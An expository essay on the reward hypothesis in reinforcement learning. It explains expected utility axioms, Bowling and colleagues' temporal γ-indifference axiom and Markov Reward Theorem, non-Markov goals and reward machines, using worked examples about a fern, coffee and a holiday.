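# The reward hypothesis: when a utility over histories can be written as reward and discounting

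## The reward hypothesis and the theory of expected utility

The reward hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act from a numerical signal. According to the hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximizing the expected value of the sum of the rewards an agent receives, where a reward is a single number received at each step. For example, AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, received a reward of 0 for every move until the last, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The hypothesis covers every goal anyone might have, including goals that are harder to express as rewards than winning at Go.

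Richard Sutton posted the hypothesis on a web page in 2004. Michael Littman published a piece about it in 2017, and Sutton and Andrew Barto included it in the 2018 edition of their textbook. Taha credits Sutton alone in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, while Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) credit both Sutton and Littman in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The reward hypothesis has an important consequence if one also accepts this definition. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) infer that if all goals are reward maximisation and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

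The reward hypothesis is easy to confuse with a later claim that has a similar name. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise its hunger in a real forest needs perception to find good nuts, planning to choose where to hide them and memory to get them back. Silver and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this claim, about which abilities come from pursuing one goal, with the claim that rewards can represent all goals. Neither claim implies the other. The squirrel would still need its memory even if some human purpose could not be written as a reward. If rewards could express every purpose, we still wouldn't know whether maximising any one of them produces general intelligence or a narrow skill.

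The subject here is only the older claim, about goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among the dogmas of their field, but concede that it hardly deserves the name. Its purpose, they say, was to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done earlier in economics. The comparison is useful because there is now a theorem giving exact conditions for the expected utility hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues want a similar result for reward, so they look for the conditions on a goal under which the reward hypothesis is true, instead of affirming or refuting it.

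### Transitions, histories and returns

Suppose Ana keeps a fern. Each morning she feels whether the soil is dry or moist, then either waters the plant or leaves it alone. A transition is one morning's observation and action, such as (dry, water). A history is a finite sequence of transitions, and the empty history has length zero. In papers that describe the world by its states, a transition is a state, an action and the next state, and a history is called a "trajectory".

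A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each situation. "Water whenever the soil is dry" is a policy. Ana cannot be sure how fast the soil will dry, so this policy and the facts about the room and the pot together determine only a probability distribution over histories, called a lottery.

Suppose next that tomorrow's soil depends only on today's soil, today's action and chance, and that the reward doesn't depend on anything earlier either. Then caring for the fern is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. It would no longer be an MDP if soaking the pot last week kept the soil moist for longer than Ana could predict from how it feels this morning.

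Now for the reward. Let (moist, leave) earn 2, (dry, water) earn 1, (moist, water) earn 0 and (dry, leave) earn −4. This is a Markov reward, since each number depends on the latest transition alone. A discount is a factor that multiplies the value of everything after a given transition. A discount function may give each transition a factor of its own, but for the fern a constant ½ will do, which is far steeper than most practitioners would choose and makes the arithmetic easy. The return of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards. For the history (dry, water), (moist, leave), (dry, leave) the return is

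1 + ½ · 2 + ¼ · (−4) = 1.

Without the discount, the sum would be 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. Ana's neglect on the third morning lowers the undiscounted sum by four points and the discounted sum by one.

In this example the numbers came first and determined a ranking of histories. The reward hypothesis concerns the reverse problem: starting from what Ana wants for her fern, whether any table of rewards and discounts reproduces it.

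### Four axioms and a utility

Economists had worked on a version of this problem without time steps since the eighteenth century. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli were each puzzled by the St. Petersburg game, whose expected winnings are infinite although hardly anyone would pay much to play it. They independently proposed that people maximise expected "utility" instead of expected money, and that an extra coin adds less utility for someone who already has many. Frank Ramsey gave the first formal axioms for this idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later refined them into the form that decision theorists now use.

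A plain ranking of outcomes contains too little information to settle choices that involve chance. Suppose Ana prefers x to y and y to z. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that this does not determine whether she would rather have y for certain or toss a fair coin between x and z, because the ranking omits how much better x is than y. So the theory starts from a preference relation on lotteries, a ranking that specifies which of two lotteries is at least as good as the other. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that the two are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B runs A with probability p and B otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are as follows.

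1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Ana may be indifferent, but she may not decline to compare.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her preferences never run in a circle.
3. Independence: for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. If she likes an apple at least as much as a banana, then she likes a coin that pays an apple or chocolate at least as much as the same coin paying a banana or chocolate.
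4. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Between something better and something worse there is always a gamble at which she breaks even.

Independence was the axiom people doubted most when the theorem was new, and it conflicts with several goals that practitioners care about. In the argument for it that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh present, someone has already tossed the coin and is hiding the result. If the result gives C, Ana's choice between A and B makes no difference. If it doesn't, she is simply choosing between A and B. C gives her no reason to change her mind in either case.

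The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least as large as its expected value under B. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that the functions that represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form a·u + b with a greater than zero.

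The proof works by calibration, and one can carry it out by hand. Put the reward table aside and let Ana judge four histories of three mornings each:

- Best: (moist, leave) on all three mornings.
- Prompt: (dry, water), then (moist, leave) twice.
- Late: (dry, leave), then (dry, water), then (moist, leave).
- Worst: (dry, leave) on all three mornings.

We set u(Best) = 1 and u(Worst) = 0. Ana then chooses between Prompt for certain and a gamble that yields Best with probability p and Worst otherwise. She takes the gamble at p = 0.95 and refuses it at p = 0.6, so by continuity there is a break-even probability in between. If it is 0.8, then the utility of Prompt is 0.8, because the gamble she finds equally good has expected utility 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0. Likewise, if her break-even probability for Late is 0.3, then its utility is 0.3.

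We can use these numbers to predict a choice she has not yet faced. Suppose she must choose between Prompt for certain and a fair coin flip between Best and Late. By independence, she can replace Late with the gamble she considers equally good, a 0.3 chance of Best and a 0.7 chance of Worst. The coin flip then gives Best with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.65 and Worst with probability 0.35. She considers Prompt as good as a 0.8 chance of Best and a 0.2 chance of Worst. She prefers the gamble with the larger chance of Best, so she chooses Prompt. Taking the expected value of u is a shorter way of making these substitutions.

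The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary, and this is all that "up to positive affine transformation" means. Had Ana's utilities run from −10 to 10, Prompt would have come out at 6, Late at −4 and the coin at 3, with every comparison unchanged. Calling one history "twice as good" as another therefore has no meaning, since moving the zero changes the ratio. Ratios of differences, however, stay the same. The gap between Late and Prompt is 2.5 times the gap between Prompt and Best on both the first scale (0.5 against 0.2) and the second (10 against 4). Ana's preferences therefore fix how large one improvement is relative to another, and the arguments that lead from utility to reward and discounting depend on this.

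### Goals before environments

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works for outcomes of any kind, so applying it to an agent requires choosing what the outcomes are. Bowling and colleagues choose finite histories of observations and actions. They define a goal as a preference relation on lotteries over these histories, stated without mentioning any environment.

The environment enters afterwards. Formally it is a rule e that gives the probability of each next observation after any history so far, just as a policy π gives the probability of each next action. Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the chance that it occurs:

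Pr(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = e(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

and so on up to the nth action. Each policy thus yields a lottery over histories of length n, and Ana ranks policies by ranking their lotteries. If she moves the fern to a hotter room, e changes, and so does the lottery that results from watering whenever the soil is dry. Her ranking of lotteries stays as it was. She could have stated it before she knew which room the fern would stand in.

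Abel, Precup and colleagues instead began with a fixed environment that has a finite set of states. In two of their three definitions, a goal was a set of acceptable policies or a partial ordering of policies in that environment. Bowling and colleagues object that if the goal already specifies the right policy, an agent only has to carry it out or write it in another form, and no longer needs the computation that McCarthy meant by intelligence. This objection depends on what the word "goal" should mean, and someone who simply wants a machine to behave in a certain way may not share that view. Such a person can still express preferences about behaviour as preferences over histories, because histories include actions. Ana, for example, can rank every history in which she waters moist soil lower. But she can no longer have preferences about what a policy would have her do in situations that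 never arise, because two policies that differ only there produce the same lottery.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh fall somewhere in between. They also define preferences over histories, but only the histories of one given Markovian world. Their theory uses that world only to determine which histories can occur, and how likely each one is doesn't matter. Bowling and colleagues drop even the Markov restriction and allow environments in which the next observation depends on the whole past.

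This generality makes completeness more demanding, because it now applies to every lottery over every history, including histories that no real pot could produce, such as one in which dry soil turns moist each night without water. Ana must be able to rank those too. The benefit is that a reward and discount that reproduce her whole ranking will work in any environment, which one could not expect of a reward fitted to a single room.

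The ranking also does not have to belong to the agent that acts. If Ana buys a watering robot, the robot learns to pursue her goal, and she may see things that its sensors miss, such as the colour of the leaves. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective when the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective when a designer supplies the reward. For an objective goal, the histories consist of what the designer observes, and the four axioms apply to the designer's preferences over them.

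The four axioms give a utility for each whole history, but not for its individual steps. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, the theorem by itself treats each history as a separate item, so the utility of three mornings need not be related to the utility of the last two. With two observations and two actions, the fern example has four possible transitions each day and 4⁷ = 16,384 possible histories of exactly one week. A Markov reward with a discount function needs only eight numbers, a reward and a discount factor for each transition, and it covers histories of every length. Most ways of assigning utilities to the 16,384 histories cannot be produced by any choice of those eight numbers. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to single out the ones that can.

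## Why a utility over histories need not give a reward for each step

Ana's utilities can always be turned into rewards, even without a fifth axiom, as long as each reward may depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t that follows a history h as the change in utility when t is added at the end:

r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h).

Take the history Late, in which Ana waters the dry fern a day late, and to which she gave a utility of 0.3. Suppose she also judges the shorter histories along the way and arrives at 0.5 for the empty history, 0.2 after the first morning and 0.25 after the second. The three rewards are then

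0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3,  0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05,  0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05.

The rewards add up to −0.2, which is the last utility, 0.3, minus the first, 0.5. The sum telescopes, meaning that each utility in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Ana can move the zero of her scale by subtracting 0.5 from every utility. The empty history is then worth 0, and the rewards along any history add up to its utility, with no discounting.

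The same holds for lotteries, because the expected sum of the rewards equals the expected utility. One policy has a higher expected sum than another exactly when Ana prefers its lottery. Bowling and colleagues therefore say the four axioms make the reward hypothesis hold "trivially".

Engineers apply the same identity to text. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a second network, called a reward model, scores the result. Training normally uses only the score at the last token. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) writes that final score as a sum over tokens. Each token contributes the score of the text through that token minus the score of the text before it, with the empty response scored as 0. In one example, the response was supposed to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers but had 10 in place of 8. The score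 dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the later, correct ones.

The intermediate scores cancel, so the sum is correct whatever they are. In ordinary reward models, these scores are close to noise. When Nikulkov used ordinary models to pick the better of two responses from the first half of each, they were right between 48% and 60% of the time. Training each intermediate score towards the expected final score, given the text so far, raised the largest model's accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9%. That expectation depends on how the text is likely to continue, so a token's contribution can change when the policy that writes the text changes. Ana's utilities involve no such forecast, because she judges each short history as a complete outcome.

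### What the whole past costs

Computing the telescoping reward requires a record of everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent cannot, in general, compute it from its latest observation alone. An agent or outside observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it at all.

The construction also doesn't make Ana's goal any shorter to write down. A table of these rewards has one entry for every history except the empty one, as many as the table of utilities had. With k possible transitions, there are kⁿ histories of length n, while a Markov reward with a discount function needs only 2k numbers. For thirty mornings with the fern, that is 4³⁰ histories, more than a billion billion, compared with the same eight numbers as before.

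Ana would also have far fewer judgements to make. If her preferences satisfy all five axioms, Bowling and colleagues' algorithm can construct the rewards and discounts from very short histories. For the fern, these are the empty history, the four single transitions and each of those transitions performed twice in a row. Ana would have to compare these nine histories, and gambles among them, however long she meant to keep the plant.

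Learning becomes harder too. If an agent treats every history as a separate situation, no situation comes up twice in the same run, and a reward received in one gives no information about any other. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also lose their guarantee of finding an optimal policy, because that guarantee assumes a Markov reward (Hyde and Santos, 2024, *Detecting Hidden Triggers*).

### Exactly one coffee

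Even a very simple goal can depend on the past in a way that no Markov reward captures. Suppose Ana wants to drink exactly one coffee today. The only transitions are c (she has a coffee) and n (she has none), and cn means a coffee followed by none. Her utility is 1 for any history with exactly one c and 0 for every other history, including the empty history ε.

With a Markov reward and a discount function, the return of a history is the reward for its first transition plus the discounted return of the rest:

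u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The transition n causes no trouble. Putting it in front of a history never changes the number of coffees, so a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1 are correct. For c we can work out what the numbers would have to be:

- u(c) = r(c) + γ(c) · u(ε) = r(c). This has to be 1, so r(c) = 1.
- u(cc) = r(c) + γ(c) · u(c) = 1 + γ(c). This has to be 0, so γ(c) = −1.
- u(ccc) = r(c) + γ(c) · u(cc) = 1 + (−1) · 0 = 1. This has to be 0.

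A discount factor of −1 is outside the range from 0 to 1 that Bowling and colleagues allow, since it would turn every later gain into a loss. Even if we allowed it, it would give the wrong answer for three coffees.

Rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't help. The empty history and cc are equally good on any scale, so the formula must give equal utilities when we put one more coffee in front of each. But the resulting histories are c and ccc, and Ana prefers c. The formula fails because a coffee at the start reverses her ranking of what should follow. She prefers c to n before any coffee, but n to c after one. The axiom of memorylessness rules out such a reversal.

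The telescoping reward can represent the goal. The first coffee raises her utility from 0 to 1 and earns +1. The second lowers it back to 0 and earns −1. Every later coffee and every n leaves her utility unchanged and earns 0. The history cncc, for example, earns 1 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, which is her utility for three coffees.

These rewards depend on the past, but only on how many coffees Ana has had, and "two", "three" and "ten" all have the same effect. So she doesn't need to keep the whole history. A counter with the values 0, 1 and "2 or more" is enough:

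| Counter before | Reward for c | Counter after c | Reward for n | Counter after n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 or more | 0 | 1 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 2 or more | 0 | 2 or more |

If we add the counter to the state, each transition includes the counter, so the reward depends only on the latest transition. Six rewards and a constant discount factor of 1 are then enough for days of any length.

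The counter matters for acting as well as for scoring. Suppose a robot should serve Ana coffee exactly once and has two chances, which look the same to it. If it can't remember whether it has already served her, it has to serve with the same probability p each time, so it succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. This is true even if Ana keeps the count and sends the robot the right rewards. A robot whose state includes the counter can succeed every time.

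The repair has a small technical difficulty. The new transitions allow us to write down histories that can never happen, such as two coffees in a row with the counter at 0 before each. Bowling and colleagues require a preference relation to rank these histories too, and the table gives the one with two coffees a utility of 2, which means nothing for Ana's goal. In an appendix, they suggest a variant of their fifth axiom that would apply only to histories the added memory can produce. They expect it to work but don't prove a theorem about it.

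### How much of the past is enough

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general method for finding what to remember from a history. Two histories belong to the same class if they end in the same state and the agent would rank all policies for the future the same way after either. These classes replace the original states, so the agent's ranking depends only on the new state.

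In the coffee example, this recipe gives the counter again. After no coffee, Ana wants a future with exactly one. After one, she wants a future with none, and after two or more, she is indifferent between all futures. These three rankings give three classes, so a counter with only two values would have to merge histories after which Ana ranks futures differently.

Other goals need more classes. Pitis remarks that the set of classes may be uncountable even if the original set of states is finite. This requires uncountably many actions, because finitely many states and countably many actions allow only countably many finite histories. Ana would have uncountably many actions if she could pour any amount of water up to a litre. But a goal can have infinitely many classes even with two actions.

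An example of this comes from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play earns 0.5, and the agent discounts later play by a factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each objective by itself has a Markov reward, and the agent values a plan by adding the two returns. Four plans then have these values:

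- play every day: 1
- work every day: 3
- play for one day, then always work: 3.2
- play for two days, then always work: 3.18

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so if it recalculates, it will play again. If it recalculates every day, it keeps playing and ends up with the plan worth 1.

The agent can keep to its plan if it remembers how far through the plan it is. From the first day's perspective, play after k days is worth 0.5 · 0.5ᵏ and work is worth 0.3 · 0.9ᵏ. Play is worth more on the first day (0.5 against 0.3), but work is worth more on the second (0.27 against 0.25) and on every day after that. If the state includes the two factors 0.5ᵏ and 0.9ᵏ, each day's reward depends only on the latest transition. Pitis's general method also adds one number per objective to the state.

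The relative weight of work and play changes every day, so each day has its own ranking of all possible futures, and there are infinitely many classes. But the agent only needs to know whether the first day is over to choose the best action. Reproducing a whole preference relation therefore takes more memory than behaving well under it. The reward hypothesis, as Bowling and colleagues formalise it, requires reproducing the whole ranking of policies.

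### Reward machines

When finitely many classes are enough, the memory can be a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal nodes and a rule for moving between them. McIlraith and her co-authors (2020) proposed reward machines, which are finite automata that specify a reward function. They observed that people usually have to program the reward anyway, so an agent may as well see the code and use its structure to learn from fewer samples.

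The table in the coffee example above is a reward machine with three nodes. The definition in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also includes a labelling function, which attaches a label to each state of the world. In Ana's kitchen the labels would be "coffee" and "no coffee". The current node and the label of the new state together determine the next node and the reward.

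We can recover an ordinary MDP by pairing each state of the world with each node. The world changes with the same probabilities as before, the node changes by the machine's rule, and the reward depends only on the latest transition between pairs. With m states and three nodes, there are at most 3m pairs, however long the history is.

Researchers were already using coffee to explain rewards of this kind. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, the agent earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it first, perhaps within the last k steps. For a single request, the only memory needed is a clock that runs up to k. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) reward the agent for delivering coffee that someone requested earlier and has not yet received. They call this reward non-Markovian "if the state only records current requests and deliveries". It would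 be Markov if the state also recorded open requests.

Several related devices have other names. *Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues) uses Mealy machines, which are automata that produce an output at each move. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses reward bundles, which Bowling and colleagues describe as finite state machines that define an otherwise non-Markov reward. The extra states let Abel and colleagues express a task that no Markov reward on the original states could express. If a task involves a long count, storing the count as a number can be more convenient than giving each value its own node. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) does this for a delivery task, with a variable for the number of boxes still to be collected.

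With all these methods, someone must decide what to remember. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues say that an extended state requires "careful engineering". Recent work tries to infer the reward machine from data instead. Hyde and Santos start from rewards that depend on the past and learn an equivalent reward machine, including the hidden events that make it change nodes, so nobody has to list the meaningful events in advance.

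Shehab and colleagues have even less to work with. They observe no rewards, labels or nodes, but assume they know how the world's states change and how the agent acts after each sequence of states. Suppose Ana usually accepts a coffee after one past and usually declines it after another, though the kitchen looks the same both times. Then the two pasts must have led to different nodes. Every such pair gives a constraint, and a solver searches for labels and a rule for moving between nodes that satisfy all the constraints.

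They also prove that sequences longer than m · q² states add no new constraints, where m is the number of states in the world and q is the maximum number of nodes in the machine. For two kitchen states and three nodes, that limit is 18 states. The result assumes exact knowledge of the agent's policy, which in practice one would have to estimate from samples. It also does not identify a single true machine, since different machines can lead to the same behaviour.

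### Whether added memory makes the hypothesis trivial

Ana's goal of one coffee has no Markov reward when a transition is just c or n, but it has one when the transition also includes the counter, even though her wishes are the same. A sceptic can go further and put the entire history into the state. Every reward is then a Markov reward, and every utility function passes the test. If failing the test only ever means that the state was too small, the reward hypothesis appears not to be a claim about goals.

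I think the sceptic is mostly right, with one correction.

Extra memory helps only goals that already have a utility function. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example in which many people compare three responses to the same prompt. On average, they choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each with probability ⅔.

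A coarse description that does not distinguish the first response from the third gives both the same reward, which wrongly predicts an even split between them. A finer description distinguishes them, but the preferences then form a circle that rewards cannot reproduce. In the model that Dong and colleagues use, a probability of ⅔ corresponds to a reward difference of log 2, so the three differences around the circle would have to add up to 3 log 2. Differences between numbers around a circle always add up to 0. More detail about the responses cannot fix this, because the pooled preferences violate transitivity.

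So if we can choose the state freely, the reward hypothesis reduces to the expected utility hypothesis. It still excludes preferences that violate any of the four axioms, but it adds no condition about time.

To get such a condition, we first have to fix the transitions. Sutton's wording gives some reason to do so, since he calls the signal "received", which Bowling and colleagues take to mean that the agent receives the reward or can compute it from its most immediate experience. Their fifth axiom is therefore a condition on a goal together with a choice of transitions. The same goal can fail the axiom under one choice and satisfy it under another, as in the coffee example.

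So it is more useful to ask how much memory a reward needs than whether one exists. The one-coffee goal needs a counter with three values, and the work-and-play goal needs two numbers that change every day. A reward model for text needs everything written so far, which is practical because a network can compute a score from a long text without a table of all possible texts. A robot that runs for years may be unable to store every observation, and it then couldn't compute a reward for a goal that depends on all of them.

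## The fifth axiom and how it yields reward and discounting

The fifth axiom restricts how a transition at the start of a history may change the differences in utility between possible continuations. The transition may shrink these differences, but it must shrink them all by the same factor. If a morning spent watering the fern halves the difference between one pair of continuations, it must halve the difference between every other pair. A preference relation contains only comparisons between lotteries, not utilities, so Bowling and colleagues first show how to express the size of a difference as an indifference between two lotteries.

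### Comparing differences by means of gambles

Suppose Ana prefers A to B and C to D, and the two improvements are equally large. In terms of utilities,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

Moving the subtracted terms to the other side and halving everything gives

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C).

Each side is now the expected utility of a fair coin toss. The two improvements are therefore equally large exactly when

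½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C,

and this statement mentions only Ana's preferences. To see why it works, imagine that she holds the gamble on the right and can swap it for the one on the left. If the coin lands heads, the swap gives her A instead of B, which is a gain. If it lands tails, she gets D instead of C, which is a loss. Both are equally likely, so she is indifferent to the swap exactly when the gain and the loss are the same size.

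If the first improvement is α times as large as the second, for some positive α, the probabilities have to be unequal. We start from u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)), move the subtracted terms again and divide by 1 + α, so that the weights on each side add up to 1:

1/(1+α) · A + α/(1+α) · D ~ 1/(1+α) · B + α/(1+α) · C.

We can test this on the fern example. Ana's utilities were 1 for Best, 0.8 for Prompt and 0.3 for Late, so the step from Late to Prompt is 2.5 times the step from Prompt to Best. With α = 2.5, the weights are 2/7 and 5/7. Prompt appears in both places on the left, so the left side is Prompt for certain, with a utility of 0.8. The right side is Late with probability 2/7 and Best with probability 5/7, which has an expected utility of (0.6 + 5)/7 = 0.8. Ana is therefore indifferent between the two sides, as the axiom requires.

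### The axiom as a bet

We write t · A for the lottery that puts the transition t in front of every history in A. We want the difference between t · A and t · B to be γ(t) times the difference between A and B. Substituting these lotteries into the last formula gives the axiom.

**Temporal γ-indifference.** There is a discount function γ, which assigns each transition a number from 0 to 1, such that for every transition t and all lotteries A and B,

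p(t · A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t · B) + (1 − p)A,

where p = 1/(1+γ(t)), so that 1 − p = γ(t)/(1+γ(t)).

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) = 1. A fair coin flip then determines which of two histories Ana gets, and she must choose beforehand which one t will precede. Either way, she has an even chance of each history and an even chance of experiencing t. Her choice only affects which history t would delay. The axiom requires her to be indifferent to this, even if she likes one history far better than the other.

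When γ(t) = ½, a fair die replaces the coin. In the first gamble, Ana gets t followed by A on a roll of 1 to 4, and B straight away on a 5 or 6. The second gamble swaps A and B. If she prefers A to B, the first gamble is better for her on a roll of 1 to 4 and worse on a 5 or 6. The difference between A and B is half as large after t, but a roll of 1 to 4 is twice as likely, so she is indifferent between the gambles. When γ(t) = 0, the axiom reduces to t · A ~ t · B, which means Ana doesn't care what follows t, as when t is the last move of a game.

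For a single pair of continuations that Ana doesn't consider equally good, the axiom requires only that their difference in utility after t, divided by their difference without t, lie between 0 and 1. The axiom is strong because this ratio, γ(t), must be the same for every such pair.

Ana's wish for exactly one coffee violates the fifth axiom. Let t and A both be a coffee (c), and let B be no coffee (n). The first gamble gives cc or n, which both have utility 0. The second gives cn or c, which both have utility 1. She prefers the second gamble whatever the weights are, so no discount factor makes her indifferent.

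The axiom also requires comparisons that an agent would never face. Unless γ(t) is 0, it involves histories of different lengths, because t lengthens only one of the two continuations. Two policies that run for the same number of steps produce only histories of equal length. Ana has to decide how a history of three mornings compares with one of two, although her choice between policies for a given week never depends directly on that comparison.

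### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues call their main result the Markov Reward Theorem. A preference relation satisfies the five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward function r and a discount function γ such that the expected value of u ranks lotteries as the preference relation does, the empty history ε has utility 0, and

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every transition t and history h. The discount function is the one for which the fifth axiom holds.

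The proof from the axioms to the reward is short.

1. The first four axioms give a utility function. Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change the ranking, so we can choose the constant that makes u(ε) = 0.
2. Define r(t) = u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone.
3. The fifth axiom holds for all pairs of lotteries, so we can take h as one continuation and the empty history as the other. Putting t in front of the empty history just gives t. With the same p as before, the axiom becomes p(t · h) + (1 − p)ε ~ pt + (1 − p)h.
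4. Lotteries that are equally good have the same expected utility. Replacing each history by its utility and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t · h) + γ(t) · u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(h).
5. Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Step 3 works only if the empty history is among the outcomes Ana ranks. The paper's definition includes only histories of length one or more. This must be a slip, because the corresponding definition for a designer's histories starts at length zero.

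For the other direction, suppose someone hands us a reward function and a discount function. We compute u from the formula, starting at u(ε) = 0, and rank lotteries by its expected value. Any ranking by expected value satisfies the first four axioms, so only the fifth remains to be shown. Averaging the formula over the histories in a lottery A gives u(t · A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A), or

u(t · A) − γ(t) · u(A) = r(t).

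The right side doesn't depend on A, so the left side has the same value for any other lottery B:

u(t · A) − γ(t) · u(A) = u(t · B) − γ(t) · u(B).

Moving the subtracted terms to the other side of the equation and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns each side into the expected utility of one of the gambles in the axiom. The gambles therefore have equal expected utility, so they are equally good and the fifth axiom holds.

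The proof shows that a weaker axiom would be enough. The first half uses the axiom only when the second continuation is the empty history, and the second half then derives it for all pairs of continuations. To check whether a preference relation satisfies the axiom, it is therefore enough to compare each continuation with the empty history.

The formula gives the utility of a history in terms of a history that is one transition shorter, so we can apply it repeatedly. For three transitions,

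u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁) · u(t₂t₃)
= r(t₁) + γ(t₁) · r(t₂) + γ(t₁) · γ(t₂) · u(t₃)
= r(t₁) + γ(t₁) · r(t₂) + γ(t₁) · γ(t₂) · r(t₃).

This is the return, the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of all the transitions before it. The last transition's discount factor has no effect because it would multiply u(ε), which is 0. If every factor equals γ, the return is the ordinary discounted sum with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on.

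For policies that run for a fixed number of steps, no further assumption is needed, and Ana prefers the lottery produced by the policy with the higher expected return. Abel and Ho (2026) stress in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the full result about policies also depends on an assumption about when one policy counts as better than another, which matters once histories have no end.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) reuses the axiom with a single constant discount but drops continuity. The same substitution of the empty history then gives each transition a list of rewards, where a later entry matters only if the earlier ones tie. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to preferences over distributions of returns with a fixed discount.

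### Recovering the numbers from choices

Suppose Ana is on holiday and each day either hikes in the mountains (a) or takes a boat trip (b). A hike is worth more to her, but it leaves her so tired that everything afterwards counts half as much. Let

r(a) = 4, γ(a) = ½, r(b) = 2, γ(b) = 1.

The formula gives

- u(ab) = 4 + ½ · 2 = 5
- u(ba) = 2 + 1 · 4 = 6
- u(aa) = 4 + ½ · 4 = 6
- u(bb) = 2 + 1 · 2 = 4

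The order matters. A boat trip followed by a hike is better than hiking first, because the hike would spoil a boat trip that came after it.

Suppose we don't have the numbers and can only ask Ana to choose. Of the five histories ε, a, b, aa and bb, she likes aa best and ε (no holiday) least. For each of the other three, we let her choose between it and a gamble that gives aa with probability p and ε otherwise. She is indifferent at p = ⅓ for b and at p = ⅔ for both a and bb.

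Decision analysts call this kind of question a standard gamble. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) asked 15 participants such questions and fitted a utility function to each person's answers. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses simpler yes-or-no questions, which ask only whether a reward is above a given bound and can also be put as standard gambles.

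We set u(ε) = 0 and, since the scale is ours to choose, u(aa) = 6. Ana's answers then give u(b) = 2, u(a) = 4 and u(bb) = 4. The rewards are the utilities of the single days, so r(a) = 4 and r(b) = 2. Repeating a day gives the discount factors:

- u(aa) = r(a) + γ(a) · u(a), so 6 = 4 + 4γ(a) and γ(a) = ½.
- u(bb) = r(b) + γ(b) · u(b), so 4 = 2 + 2γ(b) and γ(b) = 1.

We haven't yet asked about ab, so it can serve as a check. With t = a, A = b and B = ε, the axiom requires Ana to be indifferent between these two gambles:

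- ab with probability ⅔, no holiday with probability ⅓
- a with probability ⅔, b with probability ⅓

The second has an expected utility of ⅔ · 4 + ⅓ · 2 = 10/3. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between the two, so ⅔ · u(ab) = 10/3 and u(ab) = 5, which matches the formula.

The formula also predicts choices about longer holidays. For a hike, a boat trip and another hike,

u(aba) = r(a) + γ(a) · u(ba) = 4 + ½ · 6 = 7.

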